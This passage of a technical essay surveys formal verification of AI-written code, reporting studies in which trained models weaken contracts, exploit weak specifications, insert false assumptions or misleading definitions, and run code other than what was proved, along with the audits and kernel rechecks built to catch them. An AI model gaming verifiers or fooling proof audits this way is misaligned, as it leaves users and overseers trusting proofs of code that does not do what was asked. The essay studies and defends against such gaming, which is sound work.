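| Unstated side effect | Correct division, followed by y := 0 | Require y = Y at the end |
| Property outside the program's state | Repeated subtraction with X = 10¹⁸ and Y = 1 | Add a step counter and limit it |

Models write weak postconditions when they write contracts themselves. *Verus-SpecGym (2026)* tests them on contest problems, one of which asks for pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a condition that excludes only pairs in which both numbers are even, so it accepts 3 and 6. A reader could easily miss the error because the condition correctly handles 2, the most familiar common factor.

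A postcondition may also specify how two functions relate while leaving each mostly unconstrained. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software (2026)* quotes lean-zip's round-trip theorem. By itself, that theorem would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that used a private format no other program could read.

An over-strong precondition excludes inputs the program should handle, and the proof doesn't cover what the program does on them. If the precondition excludes every input, any program satisfies the triple, as *VerusEval (2026)* notes. The verifier checks that calls from verified code meet the precondition, but it doesn't check calls from unverified code.

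Mistakes in the other direction make S smaller. In another *Verus-SpecGym* problem, two models left out the promise that all but at most one of the input rectangles share a point. Without it, nobody can prove a correct program. A third model-written contract had a postcondition so strong that it rejected correct solutions. S therefore may not contain all of U, although Councilman and colleagues expect it to. Such errors mostly waste effort, because they block correct programs without letting unwanted ones through.

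Dafny requires a proof of termination by default, so most programs verified with it cannot meet their specification by running forever. Servers, however, are meant to run indefinitely. They must eventually answer every request, and a condition on the final state cannot express this.

A program can satisfy a carefully written contract and still have unwanted side effects. Pichon-Pharabod's contract for division names the original values and requires 0 ≤ R < y, but the program may still change X and Y after using them. Dafny's `modifies` clause limits which arrays and objects a method can change.

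Hoare's logic does not cover running time or memory use, because its states consist only of the values of variables. A program that divides by repeated subtraction is totally correct, but it takes 10¹⁸ passes to divide 10¹⁸ by 1, which is more than thirty years at a billion passes a second. Long division in binary needs about sixty steps. To rule out the slow program, one can add a variable that counts steps and limit its value in the postcondition. Requirements about the physical world also need a model of that world.

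Information leaks are harder to exclude because they involve more than one run. Proving that a program does not reveal a password requires comparing runs that use different passwords and showing that an observer could not tell them apart. An ordinary Hoare triple describes each run separately, but one workaround is to verify a program made of two copies of the original. Weak postconditions make leaks easier. For example, if the contract allows tied records to be listed in either order, a program could use the order to reveal one bit of a password, and every output would still satisfy the contract.

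Finally, some code has no contract at all. *Who watches the watchers* describes an experiment in which an AI agent ran a stripped-down lean-zip on machine-generated inputs more than 105 million times. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it did find a denial-of-service vulnerability in the archive parser, which nobody had verified, and a memory fault in the Lean runtime, on which the whole library depends.

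### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

A similar question arises in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The designer usually optimises a proxy, a stand-in for what the designer really wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when doing so can make things worse. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Let J_proxy(π) be the expected total reward that π earns from the proxy, and J_true(π) what it earns by the true standard. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

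J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Switching from π to π′ then improves the score but worsens the real result. The rewards are *unhackable* if no such pair exists among the available policies.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. If one list beats another on the proxy, it does so by at least 1, and counting the kitchen can at most reduce that lead to a tie. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much.

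Randomised policies make even the better proxy hackable. Suppose one policy cleans the attic on 60% of days and does nothing else. It scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another policy cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on half the days. The proxy gives it only 0.5, although its true value is 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always some informative proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward and is still unhackable.

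A verifier's verdict is a proxy with two values, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose the user's judgement also has only two values, and the model picks a single program. Hacking in this sense then requires both an unwanted program that passes and a wanted program that fails, so it is impossible if every wanted program passes. For example, a program that always returns the empty list passes the sorting test "the output is in order". The test is still unhackable, because a correct sort also scores 1 and ties don't count as hacking. A specification that every program satisfies is likewise unhackable.

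In practice, though, something usually breaks the tie between the correct sort and the program that returns an empty list. If speed earns even a small bonus, the empty list scores higher. The intended program can also fail because nobody finds a proof, as may have happened on many of Amrollahi and colleagues' Lean tasks. A correct sort without a proof then scores 0 while a proved program that returns an empty list scores 1, so the verdict can be hacked again.

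Models also write different programs on different attempts, so a model's policy is a probability distribution over programs. One model might write a proved empty-list program on 90% of attempts and fail on the rest, while another writes a proved, correct sort on 80% of attempts. The first model has the higher pass rate, even though it never sorts anything. Experiments are needed to determine whether real training pushes models toward the first model's behaviour.

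*Correlated Proxies (2024)* defines hacking in a way that better suits pass-or-fail verdicts. The definition uses a base policy, which could be the model before training, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. A model that sorted correctly half the time before training and then learned to return empty lists would count as hacking, regardless of tied verdicts.

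Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", since the search may never find the policy that exploits a hackable proxy. They conclude that preventing hacking means limiting either the available policies or the optimisation. A verifier used as a filter limits the available policies by removing every program outside S before the optimiser chooses among the rest.

### Does a complete specification leave any room?

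If S contained only programs the user wants, an optimiser could search it without limit and any program it found would be acceptable. This is a serious objection to the worry about gaming, and it is correct for a program's output. If the trusted base is sound, a program that returns a wrong quotient cannot be verified against the hardened division contract, and one that returns an unsorted list of numbers cannot be verified against the multiset contract. For small functions with a clear mathematical definition, people can write a specification that rules out every unwanted output.

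It is hard to know whether a specification is complete. A contract may permit exactly one output, and that output may be wrong. Amster and colleagues give the example of a method that should remove the front element of an array. The contract requires the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`, which keeps the front element and drops the last. This contract is strong in Silva and colleagues' sense, and a program that drops the last element verifies against it. Even after a proof that a contract allows only one output, someone still has to compare that output with the request.

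People also overestimate how tightly a specification constrains a program. Human annotators had judged whether each specification in a benchmark of 218 methods captured its task. Silva and colleagues found 19 that the annotators had labelled strong but that allowed more than one output for the same input. For each, they produced a second verified program and an input on which it gave a different answer.

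Many tasks have no single right output. A compressor's contract, for example, deliberately allows any file that decompresses to the original, because fixing the file byte for byte would forbid every improvement in compression. Which compressor is better then depends on output size and speed. These are matters of degree, so developers measure them with a benchmark, and an optimiser can exploit the benchmark, as happened with GenDB-V.

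Completeness can also be expensive. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for a messy real-world application, a full specification is often harder to write than the application and longer too. Sorting is a favourable case, because two short conditions pin down the output of a long and heavily optimised program. The ladder problem is less favourable. The missing postcondition is that the result equals the sum of

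⌊(gap − 1) / dist⌋

over all the gaps, counting the one from the floor to the lowest rung, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This is nearly the program's own loop, written as a formula. If a model wrongly believes that a step exactly equal to the limit is too long, it will probably make that mistake in both the formula and the code, and the proof will succeed.

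## What models do when trained against a verifier

In reinforcement learning, a model can be rewarded when its output passes a verifier. What the model learns depends heavily on who writes the specification. A model that writes its own specification can earn the reward by weakening it. If someone else has fixed the specification, the model has to find a program that meets it and a proof that it does.

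### When the model writes the specification

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write contracts for finished code. The model receives a Dafny program without annotations and adds preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants without changing the code. Contracts for the same code can differ in how much of its behavior they specify. The team used five sizes of Qwen-2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

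Little Dafny code exists, so the team generated its own training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, translated Python programs into Dafny and wrote contracts for them, and the team kept the programs that passed the verifier. The Qwen models first learned to imitate a few thousand of these programs, then trained on 4,500 others with reinforcement learning, which at first rewarded only output that compiled and passed the verifier.

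The training method, called GRPO, samples a group of answers to each task (four in this study) and compares each answer's reward r with the average of its group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes answers that score above the average for their group more likely. Suppose a model writes four answers to the same problem. Three contain strong contracts that fail to verify, and the fourth contains a weak contract that passes. Only the fourth beats the average, so the model shifts towards weak contracts. Dropping the hardest clause is often the easiest way to pass, because one unproved clause makes the whole program fail. A model that could prove each of five clauses 80% of the time, independently, would prove all five only 33% of the time.

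The pass rate rose steeply during training, but contract quality declined. The models left out clauses they could not prove and wrote others that are always true. One contract guaranteed that "abc" equals "abc" and that 11 is greater than 10. Another guaranteed that the length of a list is at least zero.

A third program searches a square grid for the letter p. Claude's contract requires the grid to contain a p and guarantees that the returned position holds one. The contract from the model trained only to pass the verifier guarantees that each coordinate is at least −1 and less than the width of the grid. A program that always returned the top left corner would satisfy this second contract.

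### A reward for stronger contracts

Yan and colleagues then added a reward for contracts at least as strong as Claude's. Write P and Q for the precondition and postcondition of Claude's contract, and P′ and Q′ for those of the model's. Dafny has to prove two implications:

P ⇒ P′

P ⇒ (Q′ ⇒ Q)

The first check requires the new contract to accept every input that Claude's contract accepts, so the model cannot gain by excluding difficult inputs. The second requires the new contract to permit, on those inputs, only outputs that Claude's also permits. By Hoare's consequence rule, any program that meets the new contract then meets Claude's as well. The contract `requires false` fails the first check, and `ensures true` fails the second unless Claude's postcondition also permits every output.

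The table gives each model's results on 512 programs kept out of training. The number before the slash is the percentage of programs that verified, and the number after it is the percentage that also had a contract at least as strong as Claude's.

| Model size | Imitation only | Reward for verifying | Added reward for strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 |
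| 1.5B | 41.6 / 22.1 | 86.0 / 27.0 | 72.4 / 40.4 |
| 3B | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
| 7B | 53.3 / 27.9 | 89.1 / 30.7 | 78.1 / 49.8 |
| 14B | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

The training curves show the decline in quality. The versions in the table still wrote slightly more strong contracts than the models did before reinforcement learning, so they would not count as hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires a worse result than the starting policy. But nearly all the newly verified programs had weak contracts. At 14B, strong contracts made up 54% of verified programs after imitation, 40% after training on the verifier's verdict, and 64% with the added reward.

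At 14B, the added reward lowered the pass rate by about 7 points and raised the share of strong contracts by 18 points. For the smallest model, the pass rate fell by 27 points and the share of strong contracts rose by 9. A small model often cannot prove the stronger clauses, so the added reward lowers its pass rate more.

The reward nearly eliminated empty contracts, but many contracts were still too weak. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of a 3B model trained this way and found 60 contracts that were too weak, 51 that Dafny could not prove and 4 that were trivial.

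The comparison with Claude's contract can also miss weaknesses in the model's contract. For the princess program, the model trained with the added reward wrote a contract that covers a grid with no p, for which the program returns (−1, −1). Claude's contract excluded that case, and the paper calls the model's contract strictly stronger. As printed, however, the model's contract allows mixed answers such as (−1, 0), which Claude's contract forbids. Dafny makes the comparison inside the program, so it may have relied on the fact that this code never returns a mixed answer.

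### Grading contracts by the wrong answers they exclude

The reward for strength is all or nothing, so it stops rising once a contract is as strong as Claude's. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded reward instead. The researchers run each program on inputs that a language model suggests, record the outputs and replace them with wrong ones, which a good contract should reject.

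One of their programs returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] it returns 5, and the wrong answers are 3, 14 and 100. For the empty array the wrong answer is 99. A contract whose precondition is a non-empty array and whose postcondition is a result no smaller than any element excludes only the 3. If the postcondition also requires the result to be an element of the array, the contract excludes 14 and 100 as well. The 99 still passes because the contract doesn't cover empty arrays.

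The reward adds up like this, and each part counts only if the earlier ones succeeded:

- 0.05 if the output contains readable Dafny code;
- 0.15 if the code compiles;
- 0.30 if it verifies;
- 0.50 times the share of wrong answers that the contract rejects.

Under this scheme alone, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, while a serious contract that compiled but failed to verify would earn 0.20. The model might then learn to write empty contracts. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues give a total score of zero to any output with clauses such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. Output that changes the code or adds an unproved assumption also gets zero.

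In another example, a program checks whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference contract requires only that such an item exists if the program answers "yes", so a program that always answered "no" would satisfy it. This contract rejects 2 of 8 wrong answers. A model trained with an all-or-nothing reward like Yan and colleagues' added that the answer must be "yes" if the first item matches. The resulting contract was stronger than the reference, so it earned the full reward, but it rejected only 5 of the 8. The model trained with the graded reward wrote that the answer is "yes" exactly when some item matches, which rejects all 8.

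On average the gains were modest. The main test used 232 harder programs, many of them chains of functions that call one another. With eight attempts per program, the results were:

| Model | Programs verified | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B, imitation only | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| The same, with an all-or-nothing reward for strength | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| The same, with the graded reward | 16.8% | 27.0% |
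| OpenAI's GPT-5.1, not trained for the task | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Huang and colleagues think stronger contracts helped more programs pass verification because a caller's proof can use only what the called function's contract guarantees, as in the `Divide` example.

They also trained 1.5B models with parts of the reward removed. Without the wrong-answer test, the share of wrong answers rejected on a single attempt fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for verifying, the share rose to 29.4%, but fewer programs verified than before reinforcement learning began. That model had learned to write strict contracts without making sure Dafny could prove them.

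Both studies score a contract against existing code, or against another contract written for that code, and neither gives the model a user's request. If the code has a bug, the best-scoring contract describes the bug. Yan and colleagues tried their trained model on a faulty absolute-value function that returned negative numbers unchanged. The model wrote a contract requiring that the result never be negative, and Dafny rejected the program. A programmer would want that warning, but during training the same contract would have received no reward for verification.

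### When the specification is fixed but weak

Fixing the contract in advance stops the model from choosing an easier one, but the fixed contract may still be easy to exploit. In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained open-weight models to write Dafny programs for given contracts. The tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming exercises. The verified share rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the models were exploiting weak contracts instead of solving the exercises.

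Tan calls this specification hacking. When Tan removed the underspecified tasks and let the model revise its work over several turns, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs used different tasks and methods, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the first result was hacking. But the first run shows that training can push a model towards programs that, like the empty-list sort, meet the specification but miss its purpose.

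### An audit that outranks the verifier

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, also hold the contract fixed, and they designed the reward so that the model gains nothing by changing it. In the main task, the model receives a contract and writes the code and the proof annotations. It has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read the errors, run the code and submit, and its best submission counts. The team trained Qwen3 models from 1.7B to 14B and a 35B Qwen3.6 model.

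A plain pass-or-fail reward teaches nothing when every attempt in a group fails, because all the answers then equal the average. Ma and colleagues therefore give partial credit for the proof obligations a program meets. They sort the obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as staying within an array), loop invariants and termination. For each category c, let N be the number of obligations the task contains and e the number of failures the verifier reports. The score for the category is

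r_c = max(0, N − e) / N.

The obligation ratio Ω is a weighted average of these scores over the categories the task uses:

Ω = Σ w_c·r_c / Σ w_c

When the model writes code, postconditions have weight 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task has two postconditions and two safety obligations, and a program fails one postcondition. Then

Ω = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67.

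If all obligations had equal weight, a program could score well by meeting the easy ones and ignoring the postcondition. The task sets the counts N before the model writes anything, so the model gains nothing by adding easy obligations such as the invariant `true`.

An integrity audit then makes two checks on each submission. One extracts the contract from the submitted program and compares it, clause by clause, with the original. Reformatting passes, but weakening a postcondition or adding a precondition fails. The other looks for unproved assumptions. The final score is

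s = Ω − 1·[contract changed] − 3·[unproved assumption] + 2·[verified and passed both checks],

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. This ranks the possible outcomes as follows:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with the contract intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest attempt that fails to verify | 0 to 1 |
| Verified after the model changed the contract | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
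| Unproved assumption | −2 or lower |

If a model weakens the contract and then proves everything, its Ω is at most 1. It loses 1 for the change and gets no bonus, so it scores at most 0. An honest program scores at least 0, even if it fails every obligation. If the reward relied on the verifier alone, the weakened version would score 3, the same as a real solution.

In one logged case, the 35B model had to add proof annotations to a method that collects the even numbers in an array. It first replaced the `for` loop with a `while` loop, which the audit rejected. Its third submission contained almost no program, perhaps because of a formatting error. Dafny reported success because nothing was left to prove, but the audit found that the contract was missing, and the submission scored −0.6. The model then restored the original program, added the missing invariant and scored 3.

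Early in training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. For the 35B model on Dafny tasks, the rate fell to near zero. Some of the early failures were probably clumsy edits like the rewritten loop. The result shows that models stop changing the contract when doing so lowers their reward. Ma and colleagues report no run without the audit, so we don't know how often models would have changed the contract otherwise.

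Partial credit also caused problems. In a second task, where the model only repairs missing annotations, Ma and colleagues wanted to test whether its invariants were as informative as those in a reference proof. One way to do this was to add the reference invariants to the loop and see whether Dafny could prove them. But Dafny can assume all of a loop's invariants while checking that one iteration preserves them, so the added invariants could be used in their own proof. Programs with empty invariants passed most of these checks. When the team inserted the same statements as separate assertions instead, the pass rate fell to about a third of its previous level.

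### How well the audited reward worked

The main measure is the share of programs that pass both the verifier and the audit on tasks kept out of training. DafnyBench is a collection of human-written Dafny programs. SWE-Proof is based on real bug reports and feature requests for Python projects, each with a specification of the required behaviour written for Nagini, a Python verifier.

| Model | DafnyBench | SWE-Proof |
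|---|---|---|
| 35B before training | 66.1% | 56.3% |
| 35B after training | 93.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, not trained for the task | 97.6% | 97.3% |

On DafnyBench, an otherwise identical run with a pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%, while training the model to imitate reference solutions lowered its score to 53.2%. The four smaller models gained between 8 and 13 points and finished between 27% and 53%. Ma and colleagues report the version of each model that scored best on the held-out tasks, which makes the results a little better than they would be on fresh tasks.

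The audit guarantees that the program meets the original contract, but it does not test whether that contract was adequate. DafnyBench contracts have a median of two postconditions. Ma and colleagues did not report how many of the verified DafnyBench programs do what the original programs did, which would be worth checking given Tan's result.

### A proved model and a failing patch

In a further experiment on SWE-Proof, the 35B model also had to fix the project. Each submission contained a patch to the project's real code, along with a Nagini program and its proof. The patch counted as resolving the issue if it passed the project's own tests, which the model never saw. A second model, which Ma and colleagues had trained only to write proof annotations and then frozen, could help with the proof.

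Full verification rose from 76.1% of held-out tasks to a peak of 88.1%, and the share of patches that passed the tests rose from 59.6% to a peak of 72.5%. These peaks come from different evaluations, but the final evaluation measured both on the same attempts. Of the 109 tasks, 95 ended with a verified program and 79 with a patch that passed the tests, so at least 16 had a valid proof but a patch that failed.

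Before this training, 83 tasks had a valid proof and 65 had a working patch, so at least 18 had a valid proof but a failing patch. Training raised both numbers but barely narrowed the gap. In a run without the helper model, verified programs rose from 92 to 98 and working patches only from 68 to 69, though neither trend was statistically significant.

The proof covers the Nagini program, a separate model of the behaviour that the fix requires. Nothing proves that the patched project behaves like that model. Even an agent that understands the requirement and isn't gaming it can prove it for the model and then edit the wrong function in the project. The true gap may also exceed these figures, because the tests can miss faulty patches.

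### Optimisation pressure in larger models

In these experiments, training shifted effort towards what the reward measured and away from what it left out. This happened even in a model with half a billion parameters, so the effect doesn't require sophisticated planning. Fixing the contract is the stronger protection if someone can write a good contract, because it removes the easiest way to earn the reward.

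It is unclear how this changes with scale. When Yan and colleagues trained models only to pass the verifier, 22% of verified programs had strong contracts at 0.5B parameters and 40% did at 14B. A more capable model can prove harder clauses, so it gains less by dropping them. It may also be better at finding subtle gaps in a contract or an audit. Ma and colleagues saw a hint of this when their 35B model, after a penalty for an unproved assumption, considered whether different wording would get past the check. Frontier models in late 2026 are far more capable than any of these. Yan and colleagues' models also answered without reasoning first, and Ma and colleagues turned reasoning off because it used up space the programs needed.

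The tasks are also simpler than ordinary software work. Most of the Dafny programs are short, and a model translated much of the code in the contract-writing studies from Python. In practice, a coding agent may receive a plain-language request and write the contract, the code and the proof itself. An audit would then have no original contract to compare with the model's. None of these four studies trains a model in that setting.

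## Proofs that assume what they should prove

A model can leave a good specification untouched and still cheat on the proof. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires an ordered list containing the same numbers as the input. The model writes a program that returns the input unsorted, then tells the verifier to assume something false, such as 1 = 2. Each proof obligation has the form "if these facts hold, then so does this requirement", and an implication with a false premise is always true. The verifier therefore reports success even though the program does not meet the specification.

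A single false assumption can be used to prove anything, which is presumably why Ma and colleagues' training reward penalised an unproved assumption three times as heavily as a changed contract.

### Why verifiers accept unproved facts

A verified program depends on hardware, an operating system and libraries that nobody has verified. To prove anything about the program, its author has to state what these parts do and have the verifier accept the statement without proof. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) calls the commands for this "escape hatches". In Verus, an author can assume a single fact, or mark a function so that the verifier accepts its contract without checking its body. In Lean, an author can declare axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and most work in Lean relies on three standard ones.

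Authors also leave gaps while they work. In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, so an author can check that the overall argument fits together before filling in the details.

Every assumption becomes part of the trusted base, so it matters who added it and why. A developer may reasonably assume that the disk returns what the program wrote to it. But if a model adds an assumption because it could not prove an obligation, the assumption hides a gap in the proof.

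Different audits catch different shortcuts:

| Shortcut | What goes wrong | Audit that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Added assumption | The proof uses a fact that nobody proved | Compare the submission with the task file and reject new assumptions |
| Unchecked function body | The verifier accepts a contract without examining the code | The same comparison |
| Placeholder proof | A theorem has no proof behind it | List the axioms the theorem depends on |
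| New axiom | The proof rests on a statement the model made up | The same list |
| Altered definition from the task | The specification keeps its wording but changes its meaning | Restore the original definitions before checking |
| New definition that changes what a symbol means | As above, with the task file intact | Screen new definitions, and have someone read them |
| Use of a bug in the kernel | The kernel accepts an invalid proof | Recheck with an independent kernel |

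The axiom list is hard to evade because Lean traces it through every lemma a theorem uses. A placeholder ten lemmas down still appears.

### Comparing the submission with the task

Strelbytska and colleagues applied such audits to proofs about distributed systems. Engineers at companies such as Amazon and MongoDB describe these systems in TLA+, a language for stating how a system's state may change. The team translated TLA+ descriptions from public repositories into Verus and had agents prove properties of them. A conventional translation program produced 5,160 usable tasks, of which the agents proved 3,094. A language model produced a second set of translations. The agents proved 492 of a sample of 500 from this set, all chosen from problems they had already proved in the conventional program's translation.

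One check compares the submission with the task. Existing contracts, definitions and executable code must stay the same, and the agent may only add to them. This check skips the contents of proofs, since the agent may prove its lemmas however it likes. Another check therefore searches the proofs for four kinds of shortcut: declaring the current goal finished, assuming a fact, leaving a function body unchecked and adding an axiom. It rejects only shortcuts that were not already in the task, so the original author's trusted facts remain. It also flags shortcuts that the agent has renamed or wrapped in other code.

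An agent with full control of its machine could bypass both checks and approve its own work. The proving agent therefore runs under a separate user account and cannot merge its proof into the main repository. Only scripts running under another account can merge it, after the checks pass and a second agent approves the proof.

The proving agent can also give up by declaring the property false. It did this for a version of Raft, a protocol that a group of machines uses to elect a leader. The property was that two machines never lead in the same term, and the agent described ten steps that would break it. The reviewing agent found that the system could not take the first step. The proving agent then proved the property, but the proof showed that it held only because the protocol, as written, never let any machine in a group of two or more stand for election. The proof was valid, so no audit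 of it would have rejected it.

Audits matter even more when a model gets many attempts. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, Di, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model on synthetic data that included 6.9 million verified Rust programs. Their anti-cheating policies cover specification compatibility, extra assumptions and infinite loops. Under partial correctness, a program that loops forever satisfies any postcondition.

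With up to 600 attempts at each of 560 tasks, their model solved 49% at an average cost of $0.61 per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 54% at $39.24. Di and colleagues argue that one can keep sampling until a correct proof appears, because Verus identifies correct proofs without false positives. That holds only if the audits catch every shortcut. If a model used an undetected shortcut on 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one in 100 attempts would be

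1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%,

and in 600 attempts it would be 99.8%.

### Whole repositories: Vero

Most benchmarks for verified code use single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 43 software projects translated into Lean, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications in total. The originals include Python libraries and projects already verified in Dafny, Verus or Coq. In one version of the task, the agent writes both the code and the proofs, and in the other it receives working code and writes only the proofs. Each run lasts up to 90 minutes, and a project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification.

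| Agent | Solved, code and proof | Solved, proof only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The best agent proved 87% of individual specifications when it also wrote the code. The ones it missed often depended on a few shared invariants that it never found. Ten of the projects were not solved by any agent in either version. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can now do.

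Vero's grader takes a fresh copy of the project and copies in only the parts the agent was allowed to edit. This discards any change to a specification or supplied definition.

The grader then lists the axioms behind each theorem and accepts only Lean's three standard ones, unless the benchmark's makers have approved others. This check rejected 368 of the 21,640 results across all agents and both versions, about 1.7%. Few of these look like attempts to deceive. The most common cause was a legitimate Lean command that settles a claim by running compiled code instead of having the kernel check a proof. In a project that encodes data using 58 characters, GPT-5.5 used the command to show that converting each of the 58 digits to its character and back gives the same digit. Running all 58 cases confirms that this is true, but the result depends on Lean's compiler, which is outside the kernel. For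 this reason, 28 of the project's 53 specifications failed. Ye and colleagues classify such rejections as cheating, which they report as 14% of GPT-5.5's remaining failures, so that figure is weak evidence of how often the agent tried to mislead anyone.

The last check screens new definitions. A Lean author can define what "less than or equal to" means for a type of data. If a model defined it so that every comparison was true, any list would count as sorted, and the axiom list would show nothing unusual. Fixed rules flag suspicious definitions like this, and a language model judges the doubtful cases.

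While developing the benchmark, Ye and colleagues found a more serious trick. The task was to compute the length of the shortest route through a network. Lean lets an author define a value as "the number with this property" without giving a way to compute it. The agent defined its function as the number that the specification required, which made the proofs immediate, and then had the compiler run an ordinary route-finding algorithm instead. The proofs therefore covered a function that never ran. The algorithm that did run gave the right answer on all 20,440 test networks, but the proofs would have been the same if it had been faulty. A tighter specification would not have helped, because the agent could have defined its function as whatever number that specification required. Vero now rejects every submission that substitutes the running code in this way.

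Other agents found valid proofs for impractical programs. In one project, the program assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference code uses an efficient but complicated method, and no agent could prove more than 12 of its 19 specifications. When they could write their own code, three of the four agents wrote a program that tries every possible assignment, and they proved all 19. For 20 workers, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible assignments. The specifications did not mention running time, so an audit of the proof would find nothing wrong with it.

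Some of Vero's specifications were wrong at first. One required a decoder to treat "=" as padding, and another required the decoder to reject it. An agent cannot prove both honestly, so the benchmark lets agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible or that the reference code violates it. This option exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine projects, which Ye and colleagues repaired before the evaluation.

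### When the kernel is wrong

These audits rely on the kernel to reject invalid proofs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof contained no placeholders, and it was accepted by both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust.

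*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains the bug that the proof exploited. Lean users define a type of data by listing the ways to build it, and a type can be nested, like a tree that keeps its branches in a list of trees. The kernel converts nested types to a simpler form before it checks them. If a type had a parameter that none of its parts used, the conversion dropped the expression in that position, so the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression there could be used to prove "false", from which anything can be proved. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught the expression, but a program can bypass the front end and send definitions straight to the kernel.

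Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it on July 28. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Nanoda checked the position that Lean's kernel skipped, but its old version had an unrelated bug and wrongly accepted an expression used in the disproof. That bug had been public for about a week, and Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the bug report. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the kernel bug could also be exploited through comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

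A second kernel protects against mistakes that the two do not share, provided users keep both up to date. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported several. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI model specialised in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught every mistake the model found. But later release notes describe another bogus proof that both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted.

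AI tools have made such bugs much easier to find. Lean's September release fixed three more soundness bugs found through adversarial testing with AI. Lean also has weak points outside its kernel. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, researchers at the security company Trail of Bits found a fault in how Lean splits up text. The fault made Lean display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026).

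Lean's developers responded by making rechecking routine. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and, optionally, four others. Claude wrote one of these kernels and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, which assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. The compiler could still introduce errors, so the developers also made a version in Rust, which uses a different compiler.

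### Definitions still need a reader

Checking a proof with more kernels does not help when a definition is misleading. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny presents seven small Lean files that all compile. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in another, 1 counts as a prime number. The axiom list exposes two of the tricks and rechecking exposes one. Three pass every automatic check, and a person can catch them only by reading the statement and its definitions.

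*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) did the same with the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misleading version requires only that subtracting the target from the sum of the primes leaves zero. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 = 0, and the pair 3 and 3 works for every even target from 6 upwards. The proof passed six kernel checks, added no axioms and altered no standard definition.

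Software can restore definitions that came with the task, but if the model also wrote the specification, a person has to read it. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-written Lean code before trusting it, and notes that nobody had yet done this systematically for the mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026.

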